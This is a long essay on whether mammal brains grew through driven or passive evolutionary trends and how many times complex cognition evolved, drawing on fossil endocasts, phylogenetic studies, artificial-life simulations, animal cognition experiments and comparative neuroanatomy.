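Finally, Sagan counts human intelligence as one success on the one planet anyone has examined, while Mayr counts it as one success in 50 billion attempts. Simpson and Gould treat it as the outcome of a history that could easily have gone otherwise.

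## Whether brains have grown by a driven trend

Harry Jerison had many more skulls to compare than the few available to Lartet and Marsh. In *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973), he estimated relative brain size for fossil carnivores and the hoofed mammals they hunted, over most of the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. The averages rose in both groups, and by his figures the carnivores stayed ahead. Jerison explained this as an arms race like the one between Dawkins's cheetahs and gazelles, but in cleverness instead of speed. If he was right, selection favored larger brains in most lineages of hunters and prey, so the trend was driven.

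Leonard Radinsky, a paleontologist who prepared many of the endocasts in this debate, doubted comparisons of brain size with body mass, because a fossil animal's mass can only be estimated. He preferred to compare the brain with the foramen magnum, the hole through which the spinal cord leaves the skull, because a single skull supplies both measurements. In a 1978 reanalysis, he also disputed that carnivores had consistently had relatively larger brains than the hoofed mammals of their time. This does not refute Jerison, since the two sides of an arms race could keep pace with each other. But the carnivores' lead was the main evidence that predators and prey were responding to each other, rather than both responding to something else, such as the spread of open country.

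Jerison's last paper, the 2025 catalog of endocasts, draws largely on Radinsky's collection. A few of its entries illustrate the difficulty:

| Animal | Age (million years) | Estimated body mass | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyracotherium*, early horse | 52.9 | 11 kg | 0.41 |
| *Dinictis*, catlike hunter | 32 | 37 kg | 0.45 |
| *Merychippus*, horse | 15.5 | 110 kg | 0.94 |
| *Cormohipparion*, horse | 10 | 151 kg | 1.07 |
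| *Hemicyon*, predatory relative of bears | 10 | 82 kg | 0.88 |
| *Homotherium*, sabertoothed cat | 1.5 | 200 kg | 0.47 |
| *Equus occidentalis*, horse | 0.03 | 550 kg | 1.08 |
| *Paramylodon*, ground sloth | 0.03 | 1,100 kg | 0.39 |

The horses fit Jerison's account fairly well. Their EQ more than doubled between 53 and 15 million years ago, though it hardly changed in the last 10 million. The hunters fit it badly, because *Homotherium* scored about the same as *Dinictis* had 30 million years earlier, and the horse *Cormohipparion* outscored the hunter *Hemicyon*. The ground sloth, which lived 30,000 years ago, scored below the early horse. Eight animals are too few to settle the question, especially since doubling the estimate of an animal's body mass cuts its EQ by 37 percent.

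Jerison and colleagues also measured how much of the brain's surface was neocortex, the part that lies above a groove visible on most endocasts. This measure does not depend on body mass. The average share rose from about 20 percent some 60 million years ago to 50 percent today, with a maximum of about 80 percent in primates. However, the analysis does not correct for shared ancestry, so ten closely related species count as ten independent cases. A passive trend could also raise the average.

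### Testing for direction in living mammals

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, looked for a trend in the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species. They first had to decide what counts as a large brain for a given body. Where EQ uses a straight line on logarithmic scales, Venditti and colleagues allowed the line to bend:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × (log(body))²

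The line is straight if c is zero. They estimated c at −0.019, so the line flattens as body mass increases. In base-10 logarithms, its slope falls by about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in body mass. They calculated that brain size changes about 44 percent less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve for all orders fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order, and no order needed its own curve.

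The bend matters because mammals' bodies have tended to grow over time. A straight line predicts too much brain for a very large animal, which can hide a real increase in relative brain size or create a false decrease. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) found much the same curve in 4,679 species, from insects to whales. For a sperm whale, whose brain weighs almost 8 kg, a straight line predicts about 12 kg and the curve about 7 kg.

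Finding the direction of change is harder, because all living species have had the same time to evolve since their common ancestor, and without fossils there is no earlier brain to compare with a later one. Venditti and colleagues instead used differences in the speed of evolution. They assumed that relative brain mass changes at random along the branches of the family tree at some background rate, and they looked for branches where it had changed more than that rate would predict. Their program stretches those branches, so one that lasted 10 million years and evolved at three times the background rate counts as 30 million years. Adding up the stretched branches from the base of the tree to a living species gives the total amount of change in that species' ancestry. They then checked whether species with larger totals also have larger relative brains.

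If lineages whose brain size has changed more also tend to have bigger brains, most of the change was probably upward. A random walk with no lower limit shows why. With even odds of stepping up or down, lineages average no net change after either 4 steps or 16, although they are more spread out after 16. With a three in four chance of stepping up, they average 2 steps above their starting point after 4 steps and 8 above it after 16.

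Venditti and colleagues found a trend toward larger brains across mammals as a whole. When they estimated the trend separately for each group, it was significant in only three orders, which accounted for the entire mammal-wide trend. It was strongest in primates (a slope of 2.07), nearly as strong in carnivores (1.85) and weaker in rodents (1.00). They found no significant trend in bats, whales, even-toed hoofed mammals, two orders of marsupials, the order of shrews and hedgehogs, or a group that combines elephants, sloths and their relatives.

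Only three of the ten groups show a trend, but they contain 773 of the 1,436 species, or 54 percent, so whether "most" mammals belong to a group with a trend depends on whether one counts groups or species. The lack of a trend is fairly convincing for bats, with 298 species in the sample, but less so for whales, with 45, and for the shrew and hedgehog order, with 35.

Even the positive results vary between groups. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* (Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen, 2022) examined 174 living land carnivores and found that relative brain size evolved faster in the dog family and in one large branch of the weasel family. It evolved more slowly in the branch that includes mongooses and hyenas, though that slowdown appeared in only 23 percent of the alternative family trees tested. The carnivore trend may therefore depend heavily on a few families.

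Primates stand out most. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brain mass increased along more than 80 percent of primate branches, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 percent. They conclude that selection has pushed primates toward larger relative brains for over 55 million years. However, they calculated ancestral brain masses from a model that already included the upward trend, so the 80 percent figure describes what that trend implies and is not a further test of it.

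The branch leading to humans had a rate 23 times the mammalian background. The rate multiplies the variance of the random changes in brain size, and the typical size of a change grows with the square root of the variance, so changes on this branch were about 4.8 times as large as usual, not 23 times. The branches leading to Temminck's mouse and the living elephants also had high rates, about 21 and 16. Durham University's *Bigger animals don't always have the biggest brains relative to body size* (2024) lists wallabies, marmots and quolls among the other mammals whose relative brain size rose rapidly, so a fast increase is evidently not enough to produce anything like a human mind.

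The test mostly avoids Lineweaver's objection to Jerison's chart because it covers all the sampled primates, not just our own ancestors. Primates as a group, including the many that never became especially clever by human standards, seem to have tended toward larger brains.

### What living species can't reveal

The method can detect a trend only where some lineages changed faster than others. If every lineage of bats had gained brain size at the same steady pace since the first bat, all living bats would have the same total amount of change, and that total could not correlate with brain size. The test would miss a perfectly uniform driven trend, so its negative results rule out much less than they seem to.

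The analysis by Venditti and colleagues can miss cases such as horses. Horse fossils suggest a large rise in relative brain size, but their order has too few living species for the researchers to have tested it separately.

Extinction could also create the appearance of a driven trend. If lineages whose brains shrank quickly tended to die out, most of the surviving fast-changing lineages would have large brains, even if increases and decreases had been equally common. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, studied mammals that disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago and found that small-brained species were more likely to die out. This finding conflicts with evidence Klotz cites that large-brained mammals are at greater risk, and it may not hold for earlier periods. Among living land carnivores, Michaud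 and colleagues found no sign that relative brain size affected how fast lineages multiplied.

Individual fossils can reveal this kind of gap. *Small within the largest* (Ferreira, Negri and colleagues, 2020) describes *Neoepiblema*, a giant rodent from Brazil's late Miocene whose brain was smaller than living species would lead one to expect. One such animal does not overturn the rodent trend. But if many extinct rodents that lived late enough to have shared in the supposed increase also had unexpectedly small brains, the trend would look more like a result of which lineages survived. For primates, the strongest evidence against the trend would be a series of early fossils with brains as large, relative to body size, as those of their living descendants. *Cerebral complexity preceded enlarged brain size and reduced olfactory bulbs* (Gonzales, 2015) instead describes an early Old World monkey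 whose brain had become more complex before brains in its group became large, so at least some of the increase came later, as the trend requires.

### When the body changes first

The fossil record contradicts the idea that relative brain size rose steadily in mammals. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) combined earlier data with CT scans of 34 fossil mammals from the Paleocene and Eocene, the two epochs after the dinosaurs disappeared. They found that both brains and bodies grew in the Paleocene, but bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below that of mammals from the age of dinosaurs. Jerison had thought that brains kept pace with bodies in the first large mammals and became relatively larger only afterward.

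The decline lasted for about 10 million years, during one of the most successful expansions in the history of mammals. Mammals seem to have done well in a devastated world mainly by getting bigger rather than cleverer, and the brain regions that grew were mostly those that control a larger body.

Relative brain size then rose sharply in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago. It rose independently in primates, rodents, carnivores and both main groups of hoofed mammals, and the neocortex grew most. Bertrand and colleagues think competition intensified as ecosystems filled up. The older groups kept smaller brains and eventually died out.

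Several independent increases within one epoch suggest a common pressure, but the variation among species grew along with the average, as it would in a passive trend. The five groups are also related and inherited the same kind of brain, so they are not fully independent evidence. Venditti and colleagues found no trend in even-toed hoofed mammals, which is consistent with the Eocene rise. If the rise happened early and all living members of the group inherited it, their test could not detect it, because it would leave no differences among those species.

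The same fossils are relevant to Jerison's arms race. In the Paleocene, meat-eaters and omnivores had about the same relative brain size as plant-eaters. Relative brain size increased in both groups in the Eocene, and the meat-eaters and omnivores moved ahead. The Eocene pattern is roughly what Jerison's theory predicts, but the Paleocene pattern is evidence against a lead that existed from the start. The Eocene pattern also doesn't establish that there was an arms race, since the richer diet of animals that eat meat could have supported larger brains whether or not their prey were getting smarter.

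Changes in body size also make the increases in brain size harder to interpret. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) analyzed 107 extinct and 1,311 living mammals in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*. They sorted the mammals into 30 sets, each with its own straight line relating brain size to body size, whereas Venditti and colleagues fitted one curve. Changes in body size caused many of the shifts from one line to another.

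The animals with the largest brains evolved them in very different ways. Elephants' ancestors grew enormously, and their brains grew even faster than their bodies. In early toothed whales, both body and brain appear to have shrunk, but the body shrank more, so relative brain size rose. Dolphins later evolved smaller bodies and larger brains. In the human line, the brain expanded while body size changed comparatively little. In bats, marsupials, and the order of shrews and hedgehogs, by contrast, brains shrank more than the smaller bodies alone would explain.

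If relative brain size can rise because the body shrank, a trend in it need not be a trend in intelligence. Smaers and colleagues compare the polar bear with the California sea lion, which has a similar body mass but a brain about half the size. Yet in the sea lion, the regions associated with higher cognition are 3.6 times as large relative to those that handle basic functions and the senses. In the Max Planck Society news release *Mammals evolved big brains after big disasters*, senior author Kamran Safi says that a relatively big brain can have "nothing to do with intelligence at all".

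Venditti and colleagues think most differences between such lines are an artifact of fitting straight lines to a curve. They are probably right about many of them, but their curve outperformed a model with one line for each order, whereas many of Smaers and colleagues' lines divide a single order, including one for the great apes fitted to seven species. For primates, at least, Venditti and colleagues found that shrinking bodies cannot explain the increase.

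They also reject the old idea that brains lag behind bodies and catch up later. Dunbar (2026) revives it in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. Using 31 pairs of living primates and newer estimates of when each pair diverged, he finds that brains lag after the body grows, then catch up and keep growing. If so, growth in body size could have started the trend toward larger brains in primates by freeing energy for the brain. But 31 pairs is a small sample, and Dunbar sorted them into clusters by their distance from the expected line, which makes it easier to find a tidy pattern within each cluster.

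Poor estimates of body mass can create an apparent trend in relative brain size. Most accounts of whale evolution include a sudden jump in relative brain size around 34 million years ago. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that this pattern was distorted because researchers had estimated body mass differently for whales before and after that date. A consistent method based on the width of the joint between skull and neck removed the problem.

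### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Simulations let researchers rerun evolution as often as they like, which Gould could only imagine doing with the history of life. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Larry Yaeger created PolyWorld, an artificial world whose agents move, eat, mate and fight under the control of small neural networks. The agents' genes determine the layout of those networks and how fast they learn. Agents leave offspring only if they find food and mates, and no programmer scores their performance.

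Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, ran this simulated world in ten pairs of runs. In the first run of each pair, selection worked normally while the program logged every birth and death. In the second, births and deaths happened at the logged times, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The two populations were therefore always the same size and had about the same amount of mutation. The only important difference was whether an agent's behavior affected its survival, so the second run shows how much change chance alone would have produced, which no fossil series can show.

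They measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity as

C = H(all units) − the sum, over units, of H(that unit, given all the others)

where H is entropy, the amount of information in bits. Take four units that are each on or off. If they flip independently, C is 4 − 4 = 0. If all four always copy one another, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If they form two independent pairs and the units in each pair copy each other, C is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is highest in networks whose parts work together but do different jobs.

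During roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. This driven trend was unsurprising, because the founding agents could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. Complexity then stopped rising in the selected populations. The randomly drifting populations had caught up by about step 7,000, and from step 8,000 to the end they were significantly more complex, at about 0.33 against 0.275 for the selected ones. Yaeger and colleagues think that the selected agents had evolved behavior that was good enough for their simple world. After that, most changes to the network did harm, and selection removed them. In three of the ten runs complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behavior had appeared and spread.

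The drifting populations leveled off at 0.33 mostly because of how PolyWorld encodes a brain, since random mutation had left about half of the bits in their genes on and half off. Still, selection held complexity below a level that chance could easily reach. When the team rewarded complexity directly, the agents spun in circles and their complexity climbed to about 0.9.

The energy a brain uses cannot be the whole reason for such plateaus. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes experiments in which extra neurons and synapses used no energy, yet selection still did not push complexity steadily upward. In these experiments, complexity was associated with better-adapted behavior only when natural selection had produced that complexity.

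Results from other simulations differ depending on what the simulated creatures have to do. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, selected virtual organisms for movement, and their bodies became more complex than chance would predict. When complexity was penalized, the organisms evolved more complex bodies in complex environments than in a simple one. In *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* (2026), simulated gene networks reached the same level of complexity with and without selection, but reached it sooner without selection.

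Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved simple brains to run through a maze. The minimum brain complexity an agent needed rose with its fitness. This resembles a floor that rises as the task gets harder, while brains above it remain free to vary.

PolyWorld's agents are far simpler than a mouse, and about 400 generations is a very short history, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how often animal brains grew. But they do show that selection can raise complexity, hold it steady and then raise it again within a single lineage. A driven trend over one period is therefore weak evidence that the trend will continue.

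### Trends within groups and across life

Yaeger and colleagues also think Dawkins and Gould can both be right, Dawkins about a few related species over short periods and Gould about the whole tree of life. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, accepts that complexity has grown over the history of life but thinks a passive trend is the most reasonable explanation.

Driven trends in a few groups can also look like a general trend, as they did in the mammal data. Suppose that average brain size rises by 2 units in three of ten equally large groups and doesn't change in the other seven. The overall average rises by 0.6, and someone who saw only that average might conclude that brain size had risen slowly in all mammals. Using either the mammalian average or the trend in primates to predict the next change in a bat's brain size would give the wrong answer.

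The continued abundance of bacteria, which skeptics often cite, doesn't settle whether brains have grown by a driven trend. Yaeger points out that McShea's minimum test assumes that simple and complex organisms compete. Bacteria mostly don't compete with mammals, and many live inside them, so bacteria would persist even if every animal with a brain were under pressure to enlarge it. Bats are better evidence against a general pressure toward larger brains, because they have brains and could in principle have evolved larger ones, as primates did.

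Present evidence for a driven trend in relative brain size is strongest in primates. The evidence for carnivores is also good, but it may depend on a few families. The rodent trend is weaker and more likely to be revised as new fossils are found. Horses probably had a driven trend too, judging by their fossils. Several other groups of mammals evolved relatively larger brains in the Eocene, but it is unclear whether the increase continued afterward. Humans evolved within the order where the trend is strongest, so the growth of our ancestors' brains was less unusual than Simpson's or Gould's views might suggest. But the trend seems to depend on something about primates, and Venditti and colleagues leave open what that was. Candidates include diet, social life, longer maternal investment, and hands guided by good eyesight.

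## How many times complex cognition has evolved

Crows and octopuses both solve problems that people once thought only apes could solve. The crow's ancestors split from ours about 320 million years ago and the octopus's nearly 600 million years ago, so the trend toward larger brains in primates can't explain their abilities. The number of origins depends on where one sets the threshold for complex cognition, which is why Mayr counted one and Conway Morris counted many.

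| Threshold | Animals that reach it | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized brain | Vertebrates, insects, octopuses and many others | One if their common ancestor had a brain, at least two if it did not |
| Flexible learning (adjusting a learned skill to a changed situation) | Many vertebrates, including fish; bees; octopuses and cuttlefish | Probably three or more |
| Ape-like problem solving | Apes and some monkeys, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots; arguably octopuses and cuttlefish | Two to eleven |
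| Cumulative technology (tools that each generation improves on, with no obvious limit) | Humans | One |

The first row depends on whether the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had a brain, and nobody has found that ancestor. Giovanni Mussini, an earth scientist at Cambridge, argues in *Children of time* (2023) that it plausibly had none. If so, vertebrates evolved brains separately from octopuses and insects, which may also have evolved theirs separately from each other. Other biologists think the ancestor already had a simple brain, which would mean that brains originated once and became much more elaborate later.

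The range in the third row is wide because the same animals can be counted as several separate origins or grouped into one. Mussini finds three separate origins of high intelligence among the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, in baboons, macaques and apes. Two groups of American monkeys, the capuchins and the spider monkeys, also evolved large brains independently. Adding dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, octopuses and cuttlefish brings the total to eleven. Someone who treats all clever mammals as variations on one inherited brain, does the same for birds, and leaves out the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) would get two.

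Finding complex cognition in more species does not always mean that it evolved more times. Caspar and colleagues cite evidence that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of large-brained mammals and birds, and that reptiles overlap with both in several kinds of task. If fish, lizards, crows and apes all share an ability, they probably inherited it from an early vertebrate.

### Experiments on clever animals

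In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide peanuts and their preferred food, wax worms. Some of the jays had learned that worms rot within days. These birds searched for worms they had hidden four hours earlier, but searched for peanuts instead when the worms were five days old. Jays that had only found fresh worms still searched for worms after five days. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the birds could not have smelled it.

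The jays seem to have remembered what they hid, where and when. But Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that results can fit this interpretation without ruling out others, and that researchers still disagree about what kind of memory the jays have. Similarly, nobody disputes that New Caledonian crows select tools they will need later, but researchers disagree about whether the crows picture that future need.

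Parrots do well on mechanical puzzles. In 2013, Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave Goffin's cockatoos a box with five different locks, each of which blocked the next. Once the birds could open it, the researchers removed some locks or changed their order. The cockatoos tended to skip the locks that no longer mattered, which they would not have done if they had memorized a fixed series of movements. However, only one bird had solved the original box without help. Goffin's cockatoos also make wedges, piercing tools and extracting tools and use them in sequence. According to Mussini, researchers had thought only primates could do this.

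One of the most careful experiments on apes tested what they expect other individuals to do. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let some apes learn that they could see through a barrier from close up, and let others learn that a barrier that looked the same was opaque. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look toward the place where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected the person to search there by mistake. Because both groups saw the same film, the film alone can't explain the difference between them. However, the apes showed this expectation only by where they looked, which is weaker evidence than a choice with something at stake.

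Louis Herman and colleagues taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of sounds and the other of gestures, and published the results in 1984. Word order determined whether a dolphin should take the hoop to the pipe or the pipe to the hoop. The dolphins carried out new commands far more often than chance would predict, as scored by observers who did not know what the commands were. Ronald Schusterman and Robert Gisiner, who trained sea lions to obey similar commands, replied that the dolphins could have done this by learning rules about which sign goes with which action, without any grasp of grammar.

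Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested cooperation in Asian elephants in 2011. Two elephants had to pull the ends of one rope at the same time to bring food closer, and if either pulled alone, the rope slipped away. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a late partner, and they mostly didn't pull if the partner could not reach the rope. The evidence for sudden insight in elephants is weaker and comes largely from a young male who rolled a cube under hanging food and stood on it. Two other elephants in the same study never did this. Mussini lists insight in elephants only as a possibility.

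Among cephalopods, cuttlefish have passed a version of the test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two later. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported in 2021 that cuttlefish ignored a piece of prawn for up to about two minutes to get live shrimp, which they prefer. When they could see the shrimp but not get it, they didn't wait. Cuttlefish spend much of their lives sitting camouflaged and motionless, so their patience may be a hunting skill rather than a sign of broader self-control.

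Bees have only about a million neurons. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to drag a ball to the center of a platform to get sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one that wasn't glued down. When the watchers were tested with all three balls loose, most moved the nearest one, even if it was a different color. This was more than copying, since a copier would have gone for the farthest ball. But perhaps the bees learned only that a ball in the center means sugar, and moved the first one they came to.

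Barton and Barrett object more fundamentally to such comparisons, arguing that researchers take a list of human abilities, such as planning and self-control, and look for them in other species. People ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes resemble crows. Researchers also disagree about what would prove that an animal has one of these abilities, so the standard keeps changing. Some fish, for instance, used their reflections to guide behavior toward their own bodies, which surprised people who had expected this only of cleverer animals. Barton and Barrett think an animal's cognition is inseparable from its senses and movements. If so, crows and apes may have solved similar problems in quite different ways.

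This objection is stronger against claims about an animal's mental processes than against claims about what it can do. The jays chose the right food, and the cockatoos skipped the useless locks. Performance is enough to count how often ape-like problem solving evolved, as long as we don't assume that equal performance means the same mental process or an equally general one.

### Four jumps in neuron number

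*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compares neuron counts across many more species of amniotes, the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals. The researchers counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 species of birds, using the same method as the minke whale count. Combined with earlier counts, this gave them data on 251 species.

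On average, birds have about 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body size would have, and mammals about 20 times as many. This is partly because their brains are larger, about six times as large in birds and eight times in mammals. Their neurons are also packed more tightly, roughly 3.5 times as densely in birds and 2.5 times in mammals. A 90 kg Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, about half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs around 5 g.

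Most of the extra neurons are in the cerebellum, which birds use heavily for flight. The difference from reptiles there is 45-fold in birds and 69-fold in mammals. It is only 17-fold in birds and 9-fold in mammals in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that researchers more often link to problem solving. The factor of 20 may therefore exaggerate the cognitive gap, although Kverková and colleagues cite growing evidence that the cerebellum also helps control complex behavior.

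To find out when these differences arose, they fitted a line relating neuron number to mass, using a program that could shift the line on any branch of the family tree where that improved the fit. They found only four major upward shifts in over 300 million years. One came with the first birds and another with the first mammals. The other two came later, one in monkeys and apes and one in the core land birds, a group that includes hawks, owls, falcons, songbirds and parrots. Monkeys and apes share about the same line with the core land birds, while most other mammals share a line with the remaining birds.

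Kverková and colleagues regard the four shifts as steps toward intelligence, and infer from their rarity that strong constraints limit neuron numbers. They acknowledge that four may be an undercount, since many species remain unsampled. They also looked for shifts only in groups with more than three sampled species, so elephants, with only three living species, could not have been counted.

The four shifts also do not mark four origins of ape-like problem solving. The program found no extra shift for crows or parrots, which have the same relationship between brain mass and neuron number as hawks. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains about 88 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among parrots and songbirds, and that ravens have about as many neurons as expected for their weight. Crows and parrots share an ancestor that already had densely packed neurons, so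 their later cleverness is partly parallel evolution. Dolphins and elephants became clever without belonging to either of the two later groups.

Kverková and colleagues attribute the first two shifts to warm-bloodedness. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and neurons use energy even at rest. Suppose a lizard uses 10 units of energy a day and a mammal of the same size uses 100. Extra neurons that use one more unit a day raise the lizard's food requirement by 10 percent but the mammal's by only 1 percent, and the mammal may make up for that by foraging better. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its body temperature, fits this explanation because the neurons in its telencephalon are about as sparse as a reptile's.

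Fossils make the link between warm-bloodedness and large brains look weaker. Caspar and colleagues list nine extinct groups that show signs of warm-bloodedness, including several kinds of dinosaur and the ichthyosaurs, a group of marine reptiles. Seven of the nine show no marked brain enlargement. The exceptions are the pterosaurs and a few burrowing relatives of mammals, notably *Kawingasaurus*. Some meat-eating dinosaurs kept small brains through roughly 150 million years of probable warm-bloodedness. Some cold-blooded fish, on the other hand, have densely packed neurons, and an octopus, also cold-blooded, has about half a billion of them. Warm-bloodedness may well have let birds and mammals sustain large numbers of neurons, but it doesn't reliably produce them, and at least one lineage evolved them without it.

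### Similar circuits from different cells

Neuron counts can't show whether birds and mammals inherited the circuits behind their abilities from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. In mammals, much of the processing takes place in the neocortex, which has six layers. Birds instead have clusters of neurons in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Both structures are part of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain.

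Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes a long dispute between two anatomists. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in the bird's DVR resembled those in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, and concluded that they had evolved independently. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 looked at both the circuits and their development.

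The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three process sensory information in a circuit with three stations. Neurons at the first station receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and pass them to neurons at the second, which combine them. Neurons at the third send the result out of the pallium. The team injected embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells to see when the neurons at each station formed.

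The neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form do not join the circuit. In the mouse, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and combining neurons form last. The circuits also develop from different regions. The mouse builds its neocortex from the dorsal pallium, while the chick builds its DVR from the ventral pallium, which in mammals produces mostly the amygdala and areas that handle smell. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas the chick needs at least two stem cells in different places. Geckos have both arrangements, with an upper circuit that forms as in mammals and a lower one that forms as in birds.

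Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, use different combinations of genes in chicks and mice. But the two animals have very similar inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, and researchers have found matching types even in lampreys, jawless fish that split off early in vertebrate history.

In the second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Bastienne Zaremba of Heidelberg University and colleagues cataloged the cells in the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Birds again shared most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals. Excitatory neurons had stayed similar in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but had diverged in other parts of the pallium. An exception was the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian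 cortex.

In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. These sequences were highly similar across species in inhibitory neurons, but their similarity varied in excitatory neurons. Mesopallial neurons were again closest to mammalian deep-layer neurons.

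The case for convergence assumes that if birds and mammals had inherited a finished circuit, they would also have inherited the way embryos build it. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found such shared development in the cerebellum, where neurons form in nearly the same order across amniotes. The three-station circuit, however, develops differently in birds and mammals. Nobody has found that circuit in amphibians, and an early report of one in fish has not held up.

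But an old circuit could have persisted because it was useful, while the way embryos built it changed. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't definitively rule this out, though they consider convergence the simpler explanation. The first two studies are also not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno led the first and was one of three directors of the second, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025). Specialists also disagree about which of the two anatomists the results support. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, once a researcher in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

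In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both formed their wings from a forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals may likewise have evolved their circuits separately, but they started with the same inhibitory neurons and some of the same genetic switches. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) describes a widely used model in which birds and mammals also share four basic divisions of the pallium, though the number is disputed. The circuits as a whole are therefore probably a case of convergent evolution, and some of their parts a case of parallel evolution.

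The importance of this for intelligence is less clear than Quanta's headline implies. Geckos and chickens both have the three-station circuit but aren't known for ape-like problem solving, so the circuit can't be sufficient for it. The case for separate origins also doesn't depend on the circuit. Even if the common ancestor of crows and apes had it, that ancestor probably had relatively few neurons, like a reptile, and the two lineages each added most of theirs after they split.

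Octopuses are a more independent case of complex cognition than any bird. Octopuses and vertebrates both have neurons, but if their last common ancestor had no brain, they share hardly any brain anatomy. Lineweaver argues that dolphins and humans both evolved complex cognition because they inherited the same genetic switches for modifying a vertebrate brain, but this is much less useful for explaining octopuses.

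### How recent the origins are

These abilities arose late each time they evolved. Mussini combined fossil brain sizes with family trees to estimate when each group acquired the features that human culture builds on, such as tool use, social learning and high general intelligence.

| Group | Probable date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parrots | 40 to 30 million years ago | Last common ancestor of living parrots |
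| Monkeys and apes | No earlier than about 25 million years ago | Brain size in fossils and living species |
| Dolphins and close relatives | 20 to 15 million years ago | Jump in relative brain size |
| Crows and their relatives | 15 million years ago or later | Oldest known fossils |
| Elephants | By about 8 million years ago | Ancestor shared with mammoths |

Comparisons with living relatives suggest that the most elaborate octopus brains evolved within the last 100 million years or so, as the other groups' abilities did. *Nautilus*, a living cephalopod that kept its shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain that is probably close to the ancestral form. The vampire squid, an early branch of the octopus lineage, has a small, smooth brain, while several coastal octopuses have folded ones. Lineweaver had argued that octopuses have been intelligent for 600 million years without building anything,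 so intelligence hardly seems to lead to technology. Mussini answers that 600 million years is the time since their lineage split from ours, not the age of their intelligence.

Mussini argues that life has diversified exponentially, so most opportunities for new behavior to evolve have been recent. As a rough test of how much this could explain, suppose the number of animal lineages doubled every 100 million years for 600 million years, and each lineage always had the same small chance of evolving complex cognition. About half of all origins would then fall in the last 100 million years, and the chance of six independent origins all falling in that period would be just under 2 percent. With a doubling every 50 million years, it would be about 18 percent. So exponential growth could produce the clustering, but only if it was fast or other factors contributed, such as the earlier jumps in neuron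 number.

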